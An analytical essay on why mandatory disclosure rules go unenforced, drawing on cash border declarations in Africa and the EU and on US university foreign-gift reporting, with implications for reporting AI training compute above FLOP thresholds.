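# Why mandatory disclosure rules go unenforced, and what this means for reporting AI training compute

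## What mandatory disclosure is and where it can fail

A mandatory disclosure regime consists of rules that require a person, company or state to give specified information to an authority or the public, and the bodies that receive the information, check it and enforce the rules. Travellers declare large sums of cash at customs, taxpayers declare foreign bank accounts, universities declare money from foreign donors, and governments declare stocks of nuclear material to international inspectors. Since 2023, several governments have tried to impose similar duties on developers of large AI models. A declaration is a statement to an authority by the party that the rule binds. In third-party reporting, someone else supplies the information, as when a bank reports on its customer.

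Many mandatory disclosure rules work poorly. Declarations are missing or false, or nobody opens them. The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what people actually report, check and enforce.

A law can require disclosure to an authority, to the public, or both. Only officials receive a confidential report, so if they do not read it, nobody does. Journalists, competitors, researchers and nearby residents can also read a published report. But publication can expose trade secrets and security-sensitive details, so lawmakers often keep the most useful information confidential and publish a less detailed version. The public then knows that a report exists but does not have enough information to judge it.

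The newest of these duties concerns AI training. In a training run, software feeds an AI model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Laws aimed at large models often apply only above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, so developers spread such a run over many thousands of chips. Governments want notice of these runs because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, including at things that worry governments, such as breaking into computer networks. Nobody can list a model's abilities with confidence before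 it exists, but its developer has to plan and pay for the compute in advance. Early notice therefore gives officials time to ask about safety tests and protection against theft before the model is in use.

### From the duty to the penalty

Suppose a rule requires every factory that stores more than ten tonnes of a toxic solvent to declare the amount once a year. Fully enforcing that rule takes seven steps.

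1. The owner knows that the rule covers the factory. A threshold makes this harder than it looks, because the owner needs a rough measurement before knowing whether any duty to measure exists.
2. The owner measures the solvent. If the rule does not settle whether solvent inside the pipes counts, two honest owners with identical plants will arrive at different figures.
3. The owner reports the figure, on time and to the right office.
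4. The authority receives the declaration and somebody reads it. An archive of scanned forms that no one can search achieves the first half of this step only.
5. The authority checks the figure against something outside the owner's control, such as an inspection or the supplier's sales records.
6. Where the solvent or the owner crosses a border, the authority shares the information with its foreign counterpart. A purely domestic regime can do without this step.
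7. The authority penalises silence and false figures.

The owner is responsible for the first three steps and the authority for the other four. A legislature can quickly write the form, the deadline and the fine into a statute, but reading and checking disclosures depend on staff, software and access to other people's records, which cost money every year. A regime can therefore have a severe penalty on paper but no working process that would lead to its use.

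### Why likely steps can make an unlikely whole

None of the seven steps sounds difficult on its own, which is part of the problem. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984; first edition 1973) studied a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. The agency meant to create permanent jobs for minorities by paying for a hangar and a terminal that a private company would lease and staff with minority workers. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, recalls that the funds were in place, local actors seemed supportive and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. The causes Pressman and Wildavsky found were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give approvals, and agreements had to hold after they were reached. Pressman and Wildavsky called the underlying difficulty "the complexity of joint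 action".

The arithmetic behind this is short. If a result requires every one of *n* steps to succeed, and the steps are independent of one another, the probability of the result is the product of the separate probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, all seven succeed about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). That falls to 21% if each step succeeds 80% of the time, and rises to 70% at 95%. For all seven to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 98.5% of the time. A chain of seventy steps succeeds only roughly 49% of the time, even if each step succeeds 99% of the time.

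Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model behind these figures and concluded that its apparent proof depended on its assumptions and computations, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of how programmes unfold. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland case after the fact. A single failed project cannot show the typical chance of an approval.

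The weakest assumption is that the steps succeed or fail independently. The probability used for each step should be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and this can differ greatly from the step's average success rate. A factory owner with a competent compliance office is likely to know the rule, measure properly and file on time, while an owner without one is likely to fail at all three. When successes cluster like this, more cases pass every step than the product of the average rates suggests. If each of seven steps succeeds in 90% of cases, independence implies that 48% of cases pass all seven, but the actual share can be anywhere from 30%, when every failure hits a different case, to 90%, when all the failures hit the same cases.

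*Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (Demidont, 2026) models people who contest an algorithm's decision about them, such as a refused loan, and must get past eleven barriers in a row. If the steps are independent and each has a pass probability between 25% and 55%, the chance of getting past all eleven is 0.0018%. With a moderate positive correlation between the steps (0.5 on the model's scale), it is 3.2%, nearly 1,800 times as high, although no single step is easier. These figures come from a model, not from real complaints, and many of the inputs are proxies. They are not forecasts, because they depend so heavily on a correlation that has not been measured.

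The result is also less pessimistic if steps can be repeated. For example, an authority can write again to an owner who missed the deadline. If each of the seven steps allows a second, independent attempt, each step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises to 93%. One step can also make up for the failure of another. If a supplier reports every large sale of solvent, the owner's ignorance of the rule does much less harm.

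Despite these objections, the multiplicative model is useful for deciding where to spend effort. Making step *j* certain raises overall success by P × (1/pⱼ − 1), as Demidont shows, so the gain is largest at the weakest step. If six steps each work 90% of the time and a seventh, the reading of declarations, works 20% of the time, the whole process works about 11% of the time. Perfecting any one of the six good steps raises that to 12%, while improving the reading to 90% raises it to 48%. Correlation between the steps would change these numbers, but a clearer form or a better reminder letter would still do little for declarations that nobody reads.

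### When silence pays

The seventh step differs from the others, since an honest owner may never meet it. It does its work earlier in the chain, through what owners expect to happen if they stay silent. The simplest account of that expectation treats silence as a gamble. Let *p* be the probability that the authority detects the silence and imposes the penalty, *F* the size of the penalty, and *g* what the owner gains by not declaring. Declaring is the better choice when

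p × F > g

Suppose declaring would cost a solvent owner €100,000, mostly for safety works that an inspector would then demand, and the fine for not declaring is €1 million. Inspectors find one in five owners who don't declare, and prosecutors fine one in four of those. An owner who doesn't declare then has a 5% chance of being fined, so the expected penalty is €50,000, half the cost of declaring. If prosecutors fined every owner inspectors found, the expected penalty would rise to €200,000, and declaring would be cheaper than not declaring, without any more inspections. Doubling the fine instead would raise the expected penalty only to €100,000, equal to the cost of declaring.

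The probability in the formula is therefore a product of several steps, and one can infer little about it from the headline fine. The gain *g* is also easy to underestimate. It includes the avoided cost of measuring and filing, but the larger part often comes from avoiding what a declaration can trigger, such as a tax bill, an inspection, a delay or bad press.

Real owners act on the probability they perceive, which may be far from the true one. Some stay silent because they have never heard of the rule, so no fine will deter them. This formula cannot fully account for ignorance, cost and other explanations of non-compliance. An authority also cannot easily measure how much deterrence it achieves. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects nuclear material to verify that states do not divert it to weapons, expects deterrence to grow with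 its ability to detect violations but describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

### Telling a working regime from a quiet one

Judging a regime by its laws can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by its results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses countries on both. Its *5th Round Revised Methodology* measures technical compliance, meaning the legal and institutional framework and the powers of the authorities, against FATF's 40 Recommendations. It measures effectiveness, meaning the extent to which a country achieves a defined set of outcomes, in 11 areas. A country with a cash declaration law, a printed form and a fine can score well on technical compliance even if its customs officers never ask travellers about cash.

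Results can also mislead if assessors count the wrong ones. FATF now puts more weight on each country's major risks, so that authorities and assessors don't focus on low-risk areas where it is easier to open investigations and win convictions. An agency that needs good enforcement figures can fine many small firms for late forms while leaving a large, well-advised offender alone.

A second distinction is between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. If an owner accurately reports 12 tonnes of solvent in the main tank but omits another 30 tonnes in a rented warehouse, the declaration is correct but badly incomplete.

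Checking correctness and checking completeness take different kinds of work. To check correctness, an inspector compares what is in the tank with what was declared. To check completeness, the inspector has to search places that nobody has named, or find traces elsewhere, in purchase records or waste water. The IAEA's inspections concentrated on nuclear material at declared facilities until undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states in the early 1990s. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness. Its glossary now states that a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard inspection treaty for states without nuclear weapons, covers all material subject to safeguards under the agreement, not only what the state has declared.

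Incomplete declarations also make regimes hard to evaluate, because undetected omissions leave no record. The number of recorded breaches is the number of covered parties, times the share who break the rule, times the share of those whom the authority catches. Only the product is visible. If there are 10,000 factories under the solvent rule, 1% stay silent and inspectors catch half of them, the authority records 50 breaches. It also records 50 if 10% stay silent and inspectors catch one in twenty, although there are ten times as many violators. For the same reason, a jump in recorded breaches may be good news, because it can mean that the authority has started looking for them. The number of covered parties is often uncertain too, since a factory that never registered is missing from the count.

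An authority can estimate, imperfectly, how many covered parties fail to report. One way is to inspect a random sample, including parties that nobody suspects, and apply the rate of non-reporting it finds to the rest, though the estimate will miss whatever inspectors cannot see on a visit. Another is to compare two sources. Suppose inspectors find 60 factories that failed to report, suppliers' records show 50, and only 10 appear on both lists. The inspectors have then found a fifth of the factories in the records. If they found a fifth of all non-reporting factories too, there are about 300, and 200 of them are on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but a factory that hides from inspectors may also buy its solvent off the books, which would make the estimate too low.

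Both remedies work best when a rule covers many parties, but few companies can afford an AI training run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose there were twenty such companies, the authority knew all of them, and one had not reported a large run. If the authority thoroughly inspected five of the twenty, chosen at random, it would miss the unreported run three times out of four.

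## Cash declarations at borders in Africa and the European Union

Travellers can work out whether they have to declare their cash by counting it and checking the threshold and the day's exchange rate. So when a declaration regime works badly, it is because travellers don't declare their cash or officials do little with the declarations, and rarely because the cash is hard to measure.

Governments ask for these declarations because people can move cash without using a bank. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national office that collects and analyses such reports. Cash carried across a border goes unreported unless the carrier or a customs officer reports it.

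### What the international standard requires

Recommendation 32, one of FATF's 40, sets the international standard. CFATF, FATF's sister body for the Caribbean, reproduces its text with the official interpretive note. The recommendation applies to currency and to "bearer negotiable instruments", documents such as traveller's cheques that pay whoever holds them. It covers both whether people carry them on their person, in luggage or in a vehicle, or send them by post or in freight containers. It does not cover gold or precious stones.

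A country can choose between a declaration system and a disclosure system. In a declaration system, travellers must report cash above a threshold without being asked, and the country may set that threshold no higher than 15,000 dollars or euros. Some countries require a form from every traveller. Others require one only from those above the threshold, or treat the choice between a red and a green customs channel as an oral declaration. In a disclosure system, travellers only have to answer truthfully when an officer asks. "Disclosure" here has a narrower meaning than in "mandatory disclosure". A country may use one system for arrivals and the other for departures, but it must cover both directions.

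The choice of system determines whether a traveller who says nothing has broken a rule. Under a declaration system, a traveller who takes $40,000 through the green channel has made a false declaration, because FATF counts a failure to declare as a false declaration. Under a disclosure system, the same traveller has broken no rule unless an officer asked. The number of statements then depends on how many questions officers ask, and a border post where they ask none will record no violations. Requiring a form from every traveller avoids this, but produces a large number of forms marked "no".

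Officers must be able to hold cash for a reasonable time if they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, or if a declaration is false. A false declaration is enough even without evidence of a crime behind the money. Officers can also ask where the cash came from and what it is for. Sanctions must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but a country may make them criminal, civil or administrative. Confiscation under the Recommendation requires a link to money laundering, terrorist financing or an underlying crime. A trader who forgot the form can therefore expect to get the cash back minus a fine, while a drug dealer's courier can lose all of it.

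The Recommendation also covers what happens after the traveller has gone. It requires that the FIU have access to the information, that customs and immigration officers coordinate, and that the authorities keep at least the amount and the carrier's identity for use in international cooperation whenever a declaration exceeds the ceiling, proves false or raises suspicion. A legislature can satisfy much of this with one well-drafted act. But a short paragraph near the end sets a requirement that an act alone cannot satisfy, which is that the responsible authorities have enough money, staff and equipment, and that their staff have skill and integrity.

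### Laws and results in FATF's ratings

FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) compares countries' laws with their results, using evaluations of 120 countries and territories since 2013. Average technical compliance had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but average effectiveness was only 21%. FATF's own members, which account for about 85% of the world economy, scored 85% on laws and 43% on results. Countries that belong only to one of FATF's nine regional sister bodies scored 73% on laws and 14% on results.

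For Recommendation 32, 74% of the 120 countries had satisfactory laws. FATF does not separately rate how effective countries are at controlling cash at borders. The closest measure is its rating for confiscating the proceeds of crime, to which the Recommendation contributes. Only 19% of countries achieved good results on that rating (39% of FATF members and 12% of the others). But it also covers houses, cars and bank balances, so it is not a measure of how well border declarations work. A country with excellent customs posts could still get a poor rating because its prosecutors never trace property.

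The gap between laws and results may also be somewhat smaller than it looks. FATF updated the technical ratings whenever a country fixed its laws after an evaluation, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluation reports, some of them years old, so the averages leave out any later improvement in effectiveness. On Recommendation 1, which concerns the assessment of risk, the updates raised the share of countries with satisfactory ratings from about half to 75%. Still, only a very large improvement in effectiveness would close a gap of 55 percentage points. The grading scale also does not obviously favour laws, since a "largely compliant" law can have only minor shortcomings, while a system that needs moderate improvements can still earn a "substantial" effectiveness rating.

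FATF attributes this to a "tick box" approach in many countries, which pass laws without attending to results. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also look this way for a while if countries had only recently passed their laws.

Newer evidence has not changed the picture much. *About the FATF*, on the Australian website NGM, reports from FATF's 2024–2025 annual report that technical compliance now exceeds 75% in all major areas of FATF's work. After its October 2025 plenary, FATF (2025) announced guidance to address low recovery of criminal assets worldwide. *MONEYVAL* (Wahl, 2025) reports that most of the 33 jurisdictions under the European regional body of that name brought their laws closer to FATF's standards in 2024, but significant shortcomings remained in other key areas.

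FATF has begun a new round of evaluations that puts more weight on results. The first two reports appeared in December 2025. FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026), and reports on Canada and Türkiye followed in June. Countries in this round receive a list of actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* keeps the old and new grades in separate tables because the assessment method has changed. The new reports cover only seven countries, too few to replace the 2022 averages.

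### Eastern and southern Africa

A closer look at one region helps show where cash declarations go missing, which averages over 120 countries cannot do. In September 2025, the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group (ESAAMLG), one of FATF's regional sister bodies, published a study of its region that drew on the existing ratings of 19 countries and a questionnaire to governments.

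The ratings describe respectable laws. Three countries were compliant with Recommendation 32, eight largely compliant and eight partially compliant, and none failed outright. That puts 58% of them in the two top grades, compared with 74% in FATF's worldwide figure from 2022. Evaluators also grade the separate criteria within a Recommendation, and on the criterion for sanctions 77.8% of countries had met or mostly met the requirement. (No whole number of countries out of 19 gives 77.8%; 14 out of 18 does.)

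The questionnaire is weaker evidence than the ratings because some answers are missing. A government that leaves a question blank may have had no cases, may have had many and failed to count them, or may not have passed the question on to the right office. Countries that keep no statistics on cash declarations probably also run their border posts less well, so the answers that ESAAMLG did receive may well make the region look better than it is.

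With those gaps, the study's totals for 2019 to 2023 are 43,527 reports, 12,295 cases and 74 convictions. That works out to one conviction for every 166 cases, or 0.6%.

The low conviction rate cannot show that nearly all carriers went unpunished, because countries can punish a false declaration without a criminal trial. Recommendation 32 lets them impose an administrative fine instead, and customs officers can also seize the cash. If officers had kept a fifth of the money in all 12,295 cases, every carrier would have paid a penalty and the conviction rate would still be 0.6%. Trials also take time, so a case from late 2023 might have led to a conviction only after the count closed. And because some answers are missing, some countries may have reported cases but not convictions, or the reverse.

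The ratio is also a poor measure of the chance that a traveller who fails to declare cash will be punished. That chance depends partly on how often officers find undeclared cash, and the three totals exclude travellers who were never caught. The larger ratio, one conviction for every 588 reports, doesn't indicate a failure either, because most people who carry a lot of cash do so lawfully, and reports about them should not lead to convictions.

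The figures suggest that criminal courts play a very small part in enforcing these rules. This is compatible with the 77.8% on sanctions, since the Recommendation calls for sanctions to be "available" and evaluators of the law check whether a statute provides for them. Finding out whether anyone uses them would require the number of fines, the sums seized and the sums later returned in each country. An authority that recorded those three figures could quickly calculate the average cost of being caught.

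### Where a declaration gets lost

ESAAMLG's study describes several practical reasons why declarations in the region have so little effect, the most mundane of which is the use of paper forms. An officer who takes a handwritten form has met the law's requirement, but the form is useful mainly when it can be compared with other records. One declaration of $14,000 is unremarkable, while twelve in a year by someone with a modest income are worth asking about. A clerk working with paper forms can find that pattern only by searching through boxes at every border post the traveller used. The FIU can find it in seconds with a searchable database and compare the name with reports from banks.

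A second loss occurs at the border itself. In eastern and southern Africa, declarations made on departure often never reach the destination country, so each country knows only what the traveller chose to tell it. If the country of departure passed on its declarations, officers at the destination could easily compare the amounts declared on leaving and on arrival, without searching any bags. A traveller who declared $60,000 on leaving should arrive with roughly $60,000.

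This step is hard to repair because the country of departure pays to type up and send the form, while the country of arrival gets most of the benefit. Unless the other country sends forms in return, officials have little reason to spend money on it. The two systems also have to match, because a declaration made on departure may have no counterpart on arrival if the neighbour has a higher threshold or does not require arriving travellers to declare cash.

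A ministry that does not know how many declarations each border post takes cannot notice when a busy crossing has reported none for a year, or tell whether a new electronic form or a poster campaign has changed anything. The blanks in ESAAMLG's questionnaire therefore point to weak oversight as well as leaving gaps in the data.

Bribery can defeat even a well-designed system. If an officer finds $50,000 in undeclared cash and the legal fine is $20,000, any bribe below $20,000 leaves the carrier better off than the fine would, and the officer gains from any bribe as long as no supervisor finds out. Carriers are still deterred somewhat because they lose money, but the state gets neither the fine nor a record, and the FIU never learns that the cash existed. Raising the fine to $40,000 without better supervision mostly raises the bribe an officer can demand. Requiring an electronic entry as soon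 as officers count the cash, or a second officer from another agency, would be more useful, though both cost money and two officers can also share a bribe.

None of these problems would lower a country's technical rating by much. Only the Recommendation's passage on resources and integrity addresses them, and funding what it calls for is much harder than writing it.

### Cash controls in the European Union

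Poverty is one possible explanation for this. The EU is a useful comparison because its customs services are better funded and work under a single regulation with a shared database.

EU governments first tried to find out how much cash was moving. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2016), customs authorities in the then 15 member states monitored movements above €10,000 from September 1999 to February 2000, in an operation called Moneypenny. They recorded €1.35 billion, although nine countries had no specific controls on cash at their borders and contributed little. The first EU regulation followed in 2005 and applied from June 2007. By 2016 the Commission had listed seven problems with it, including poor exchange of information between authorities, widely differing penalties and uneven implementation.

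Regulation 2018/1672 replaced it and has applied in full since June 2021. Anyone who enters or leaves the EU with €10,000 or more in cash must declare it, make it available for inspection, and state who owns it, who will receive it, where it came from and what it is for. The threshold is a third lower than FATF's ceiling, and the rule also covers gold coins and bullion, which FATF leaves out. For cash in parcels and freight, customs can demand a statement from the sender or recipient but need not do so. Customs can hold undeclared cash, or any amount of cash when there are signs of crime, for 30 days, or 90 in special cases.

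The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers the first three years, from June 2021 to June 2024. In that time, travellers filed 310,042 declarations, nearly 300 a day, and member states recorded 23,097 cases with infractions, about 21 a day for the whole external border of the EU. The infraction count includes travellers who declared nothing, travellers whose declarations were wrong or incomplete, and cases with signs of criminal activity even if the declaration was in order, so the number of people caught with undeclared cash cannot be worked out from it.

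Countries record cases so differently that the totals are hard to interpret. The table below shows the Commission's counts of cases with and without infractions for 2022 and 2023, and its findings on each country's link to the shared database, the Customs Information System.

| Member state | Cases of cash with a traveller | Cases of cash in post, freight and the like | Link to the shared database |
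|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 48,089 | 8 | Reports by spreadsheet; automatic link in development |
| Poland | 42,488 | 326 | Direct |
| France | 28,255 | 2 | Direct |
| Italy | 23,823 | 151 | Technical trouble with some information |
| Spain | 20,775 | 3,346 | Technical trouble with some information |
| Malta | 666 | 0 | Direct |
| Sweden | 663 | 0 | Direct |

Spain accounts for two thirds of all cases involving post and freight. Germany and France together recorded ten in two years, and six member states recorded none. The sender of a parcel has to disclose cash only on request, and how often customs services check parcels and ask probably varies between countries more than the flow of cash does. One member state told the Commission that cash in the post had turned out to be less of a risk than people assumed. It may be right, but a country that rarely asks for disclosure would have little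 way of knowing.

The figures for travellers are less lopsided but raise the same question. Sweden recorded slightly fewer cases than Malta, which has a small fraction of its population. There may be less to declare in Sweden, because Swedes use little cash and Malta has busy links with countries outside the EU. Or Swedish customs may check less, and the counts alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

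### What happens to the European declarations

The regulation requires customs to pass declarations to the national FIU through the shared database. When the European Commission surveyed member states, FIUs in only 20 of the 27 had access to it. Three of the others were setting up a connection, one received the data through a national system instead, and one had technical problems. The Commission calls this non-compliance and says it has reminded member states of the duty many times.

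Some member states that gave up paper forms long ago have similar problems sending data electronically. Germany, which records more cases than any other member state, was still reporting its data in an Excel file, and Spain and Italy had trouble transmitting some of theirs. Together these three countries handled 42% of all cases in 2022 and 2023. Some data still arrived, but a spreadsheet uploaded now and then is of limited use to an officer with a traveller at the counter. Two member states also complained that staff have to enter every infringement twice, because the cash and fraud parts of the database are based on different laws.

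Information sharing with countries outside the EU is weaker still. Seven member states carried out 85 exchanges with non-EU countries since the regulation took effect. A chart in the annex to the Commission's report shows 33 with the United Kingdom, 23 with Russia, 22 with Ukraine and a handful with four other countries. The report's main text omits Russia and attributes over 90% of the exchanges to Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but their share in the chart is 65%. The EU's rules apply only at its external border, so each of the 23,097 infractions involved a journey to or from a place outside the EU, yet there was only about one exchange for every 272 infractions.

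Some infractions are not worth reporting abroad, since foreign police have little interest in a tourist who did not know the rule, and data protection rules limit what customs may send. The true number of exchanges may also be higher, because member states reported theirs only after the Commission asked, although they have a duty to notify each one. But the regulation also keeps the number down. It lets member states send a non-EU country information about undeclared cash or cash that shows signs of crime, but makes no provision for sending ordinary declarations. Europe therefore lacks a routine comparison of departure and arrival declarations by design, while eastern and southern Africa lack one in practice.

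EU member states must themselves report to the Commission any cases in which cash may be linked to crimes against the EU's own finances, such as subsidy fraud. Fourteen of them reported 23 cases in three years, and the Commission found the information incorrect or incomplete. These governments had legal departments and no obvious motive to hide the cases, so carelessness and low priority can evidently cause many of the reporting failures that might otherwise be attributed to evasion.

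### Penalties too low and too high

All 27 member states have penalties for failing to declare cash, but the penalties vary widely. Nineteen use only administrative penalties, such as a fine or the seizure of part of the money. Six combine administrative and criminal penalties, and Ireland and Cyprus have only criminal ones, which can include prison. The regulation calls for penalties with an equivalent deterrent effect across the Union. The Commission does not compare the amounts or report how often member states impose them, so it has no basis for judging whether the effects are equivalent. It notes that FATF's evaluators found some countries' sanctions too weak to deter.

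EU law also limits how large these penalties can be. In July 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Robert Chmielewski, whom Hungary had fined under the earlier regulation. Hungarian law set the fine at 60% of the undeclared sum where that sum exceeded €50,000, so a traveller who failed to declare €100,000 would be fined €60,000. The Court found this disproportionate because it went beyond what was necessary to make people declare. Under the current regulation too, the penalty should punish only the failure to declare, and any crime behind the money is a matter for separate proceedings.

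The judgment rules out the simplest remedy for weak enforcement, an enormous fine to make up for the low chance of detection. How much this matters depends on what the traveller gains by not declaring. A traveller with lawful cash saves only the few minutes it takes to fill in a form, so even a modest fine outweighs the gain, provided the traveller knows the rule. Someone carrying drug money may lose the whole sum by declaring it. A fine of 20% or 60% cannot outweigh that on its own, even if customs catches every such courier. Deterring these couriers therefore depends on detention and confiscation, and both require investigators to find grounds to act before the 30 or 90 days run out.

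### The Commission's verdict and the missing number

The European Commission concludes that the regulation "performs efficiently to achieve its objectives" and needs no amendment. It bases this largely on a survey that 20 of the 27 member states completed. Of those, 65% rated the declaration procedure for travellers as very good, 30% as good and 5% as fair. Most also agreed that the procedure reliably detected cash moving across borders.

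Some evidence supports this verdict. The regulation gives customs officers clear powers to hold money, travellers file about 100,000 declarations a year, and one member state described the shared database as a major source for identifying suspected money laundering. The regime probably works fairly well as a way of collecting leads for investigators. But the respondents were assessing their own work, and part of the verdict conflicts with the report's own findings. The Commission concludes that customs authorities exchange information with FIUs promptly, but a few pages earlier it criticises member states whose FIUs lack access to the database or do not use it.

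The claim about detection is the weakest. Detection is reliable if customs finds a large share of the cash that travellers fail to declare, but the Commission does not estimate the total amount of undeclared cash. Without that estimate, the 23,097 infractions could reflect a small problem that customs controls well or a very large one that it has hardly touched. Customs officers' opinions cannot settle the matter, because officers do not know how much they miss. The estimate is missing partly because the regulation does not require one. The topics that the Commission must cover every five years include the threshold, the penalties and the flow of information, but not the amount of undeclared cash.

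Random searches of travellers could produce such an estimate, but they would take a lot of work. If one traveller in 2,000 carried undeclared cash above the threshold, 20,000 random searches would find about ten cases, though chance could easily make it five or eighteen. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in 2,000 from one in 200, which would yield about a hundred cases. It is far too imprecise to show whether a poster campaign had cut the rate by a fifth. The searches would also delay thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

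Comparing records with a neighbour would be cheaper. The EU and the United Kingdom, for example, could match departure declarations on one side with arrival declarations on the other. The mismatches would give a rough first estimate of how many people declare on only one side, though the comparison would still miss people who declare on neither. Even this check would require changing the law, because the regulation has no provision for sending ordinary declarations abroad.

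## Foreign gifts to American universities

For more than thirty years, the United States hardly tried to make universities declare what they receive from abroad. This should be much easier than making travellers declare their cash, since a traveller may pass a customs desk once and never return. A university has a permanent address, written accounts and a legal department, and many of its students pay their fees with federal money.

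### What Section 117 requires

In 1986, Congress began requiring universities to report foreign gifts and contracts, under what is now Section 117 of the Higher Education Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2026), the requirement covers accredited institutions that receive federal financial assistance and offer a bachelor's degree or a transfer programme of at least two years. They must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more by 31 January or 31 July, whichever comes first. The threshold applies to the total a single source provides in a calendar year, so three $100,000 gifts must be reported if one donor makes them all in the same year.

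For an ordinary gift, the university has to report only the total amount and the country it came from, or the name of the government if a government gave the money. If the donor attached certain restrictions, for example on hiring professors or setting up a research centre, the university must also report the date and the conditions. The reports are public records.

The statute's penalty is mild. The Secretary of Education can ask the Attorney General to sue a university that fails to report. A university that loses only has to file the report it already owed and, if it broke the rule knowingly or wilfully, pay the government's costs.

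In November 2020 the department announced a much harsher reading of the law, under which a university that fails to report also breaks its agreement to take part in federal student aid programmes. The department could then fine the university or exclude it from those programmes. Exclusion would ruin most colleges, but it would also hurt students who had done nothing wrong, so universities have some reason to doubt that the department would go that far. ACTA, an association of university trustees and alumni, points out that no institution has lost access to student aid over foreign funding.

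In April 2025, President Trump added another threat with an executive order that ties compliance to federal grants and to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages for false statements made to obtain its money. A year later, the education secretary did not appear to have changed the wording of grant certifications to put the order into effect, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Recent Developments in Requirements for Disclosure of Foreign Funding by Universities* (2026).

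### Neglect until 2019, then a surge

In the law's first 33 years the department issued two guidance letters about it, in 1995 and 2004, according to NASFAA's *Lack of Guidance on Foreign Gift Reporting Leaves Schools Confused*, published by the association of student aid administrators. The department's own lawyers later found that before 2019 it had done nothing to verify the reports or to act against institutions that resisted. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *FSA’s Oversight of Section 117 Reporting Requirements* (2025) recounts this finding and what came next. (FSA is Federal Student Aid, the office in the department that had been in charge.)

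In June 2019 the department's general counsel took over and began investigating universities, and by 2021 it had opened investigations into 19 of them. Staff picked universities that described foreign partnerships on their websites or had filed few or no reports. In June 2020 the department opened a new online reporting portal. About 60 institutions filed their first reports for the period ending in July 2020, disclosing more than $350 million.

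The department presented its results in October 2020. *Education Department Highlights Pervasive Foreign Influence in Higher Education* (2020), from the private-college association NAICU, states that universities had filed between 500 and 1,000 reports a year before the portal opened and 7,000 in the three months after. The department said that 12 universities it investigated had at least $6.5 billion in previously unreported foreign money. Institutions using the new portal had disclosed another $3.8 billion from earlier years. The $6.5 billion figure is for the 12 investigations covered in the department's October report, although the law firm Ropes & Gray attributes it to all 19.

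### Seventy per cent of what?

The department also claimed that up to 70% of all American colleges and universities broke the law. The figure comes from a 2019 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on Confucius Institutes, Chinese-funded centres for language and culture on American campuses. The subcommittee found that nearly 70% of the schools that received Chinese money for these institutes did not report it. The American Council on Education (2020), the main association of American colleges, pointed out in a letter to the department that only about 100 Confucius Institutes existed in the country at the time. The finding therefore covers at most about 100 schools and one kind of funding from one country. The National Law Review applied the 70% to a third group, all institutions with foreign gifts or contracts.

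Some of those schools may not have broken the law. The council says that many Confucius Institutes were separate non-profit organisations, to which Section 117 did not apply. Under the department's guidance, however, a university may have to report money given to an intermediary that acts on its behalf and passes on the benefit. The department had never settled the point in regulations, although the statute allows it to issue them.

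The share of institutions that file reports is also a poor measure of compliance. About 265 of the roughly 5,500 institutions that took part in federal student aid, or about 5%, reported for the period ending in January 2024. But many of the 5,500 are small colleges that may never have received $250,000 or more from one foreign source, and some do not offer the kinds of programme that the law covers. Calculating a compliance rate would require the number of covered institutions that received that much, which the department does not know.

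### What the surge is evidence of

Some of the increase from at most 1,000 reports a year to 7,000 in three months may come from a change in what universities count as a report. The portal collects the donor's name and address for each transaction, while the statute requires only totals for ordinary gifts. For the period ending in January 2024, the 265 institutions added over 6,000 transactions, or about 23 each. If universities had previously combined many gifts in one report, listing them separately would have raised the count steeply without disclosing any more money. The surge also included a backlog of old gifts, which universities could report only once.

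By the department's count, the 12 universities it investigated had failed to report an average of about $540 million each. The department chose them because their filings looked suspicious, so this average can't be applied to other universities. The 60 first-time filers are better evidence that failure to report was common elsewhere, though a few of them may have crossed the reporting threshold only in 2020.

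So universities had failed to report a lot of foreign money, and many could find it once they looked. The universities' own lawyers accept this. A memorandum by the law firm Hogan Lovells for the American Council on Education states that awareness and compliance had "improved markedly", partly because of the portal and the investigations.

It is much less clear why the money had gone unreported. The department accused universities of hiding their foreign sources from the public, but universities that had forgotten the rule would also have had reason to file after reading about the investigations. The timing suggests that neglect was the more common cause. Universities filed those 7,000 reports before the department formally claimed the power to cut off student aid, when they risked little more than a legal bill under the statute. A university with a strong motive to hide its donors would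 probably have held out longer, although fear of bad publicity may have led some to file.

The surge also can't show which measure worked. The investigations, the portal and the press coverage all came within about 16 months, and there was no unaffected group of universities to compare against.

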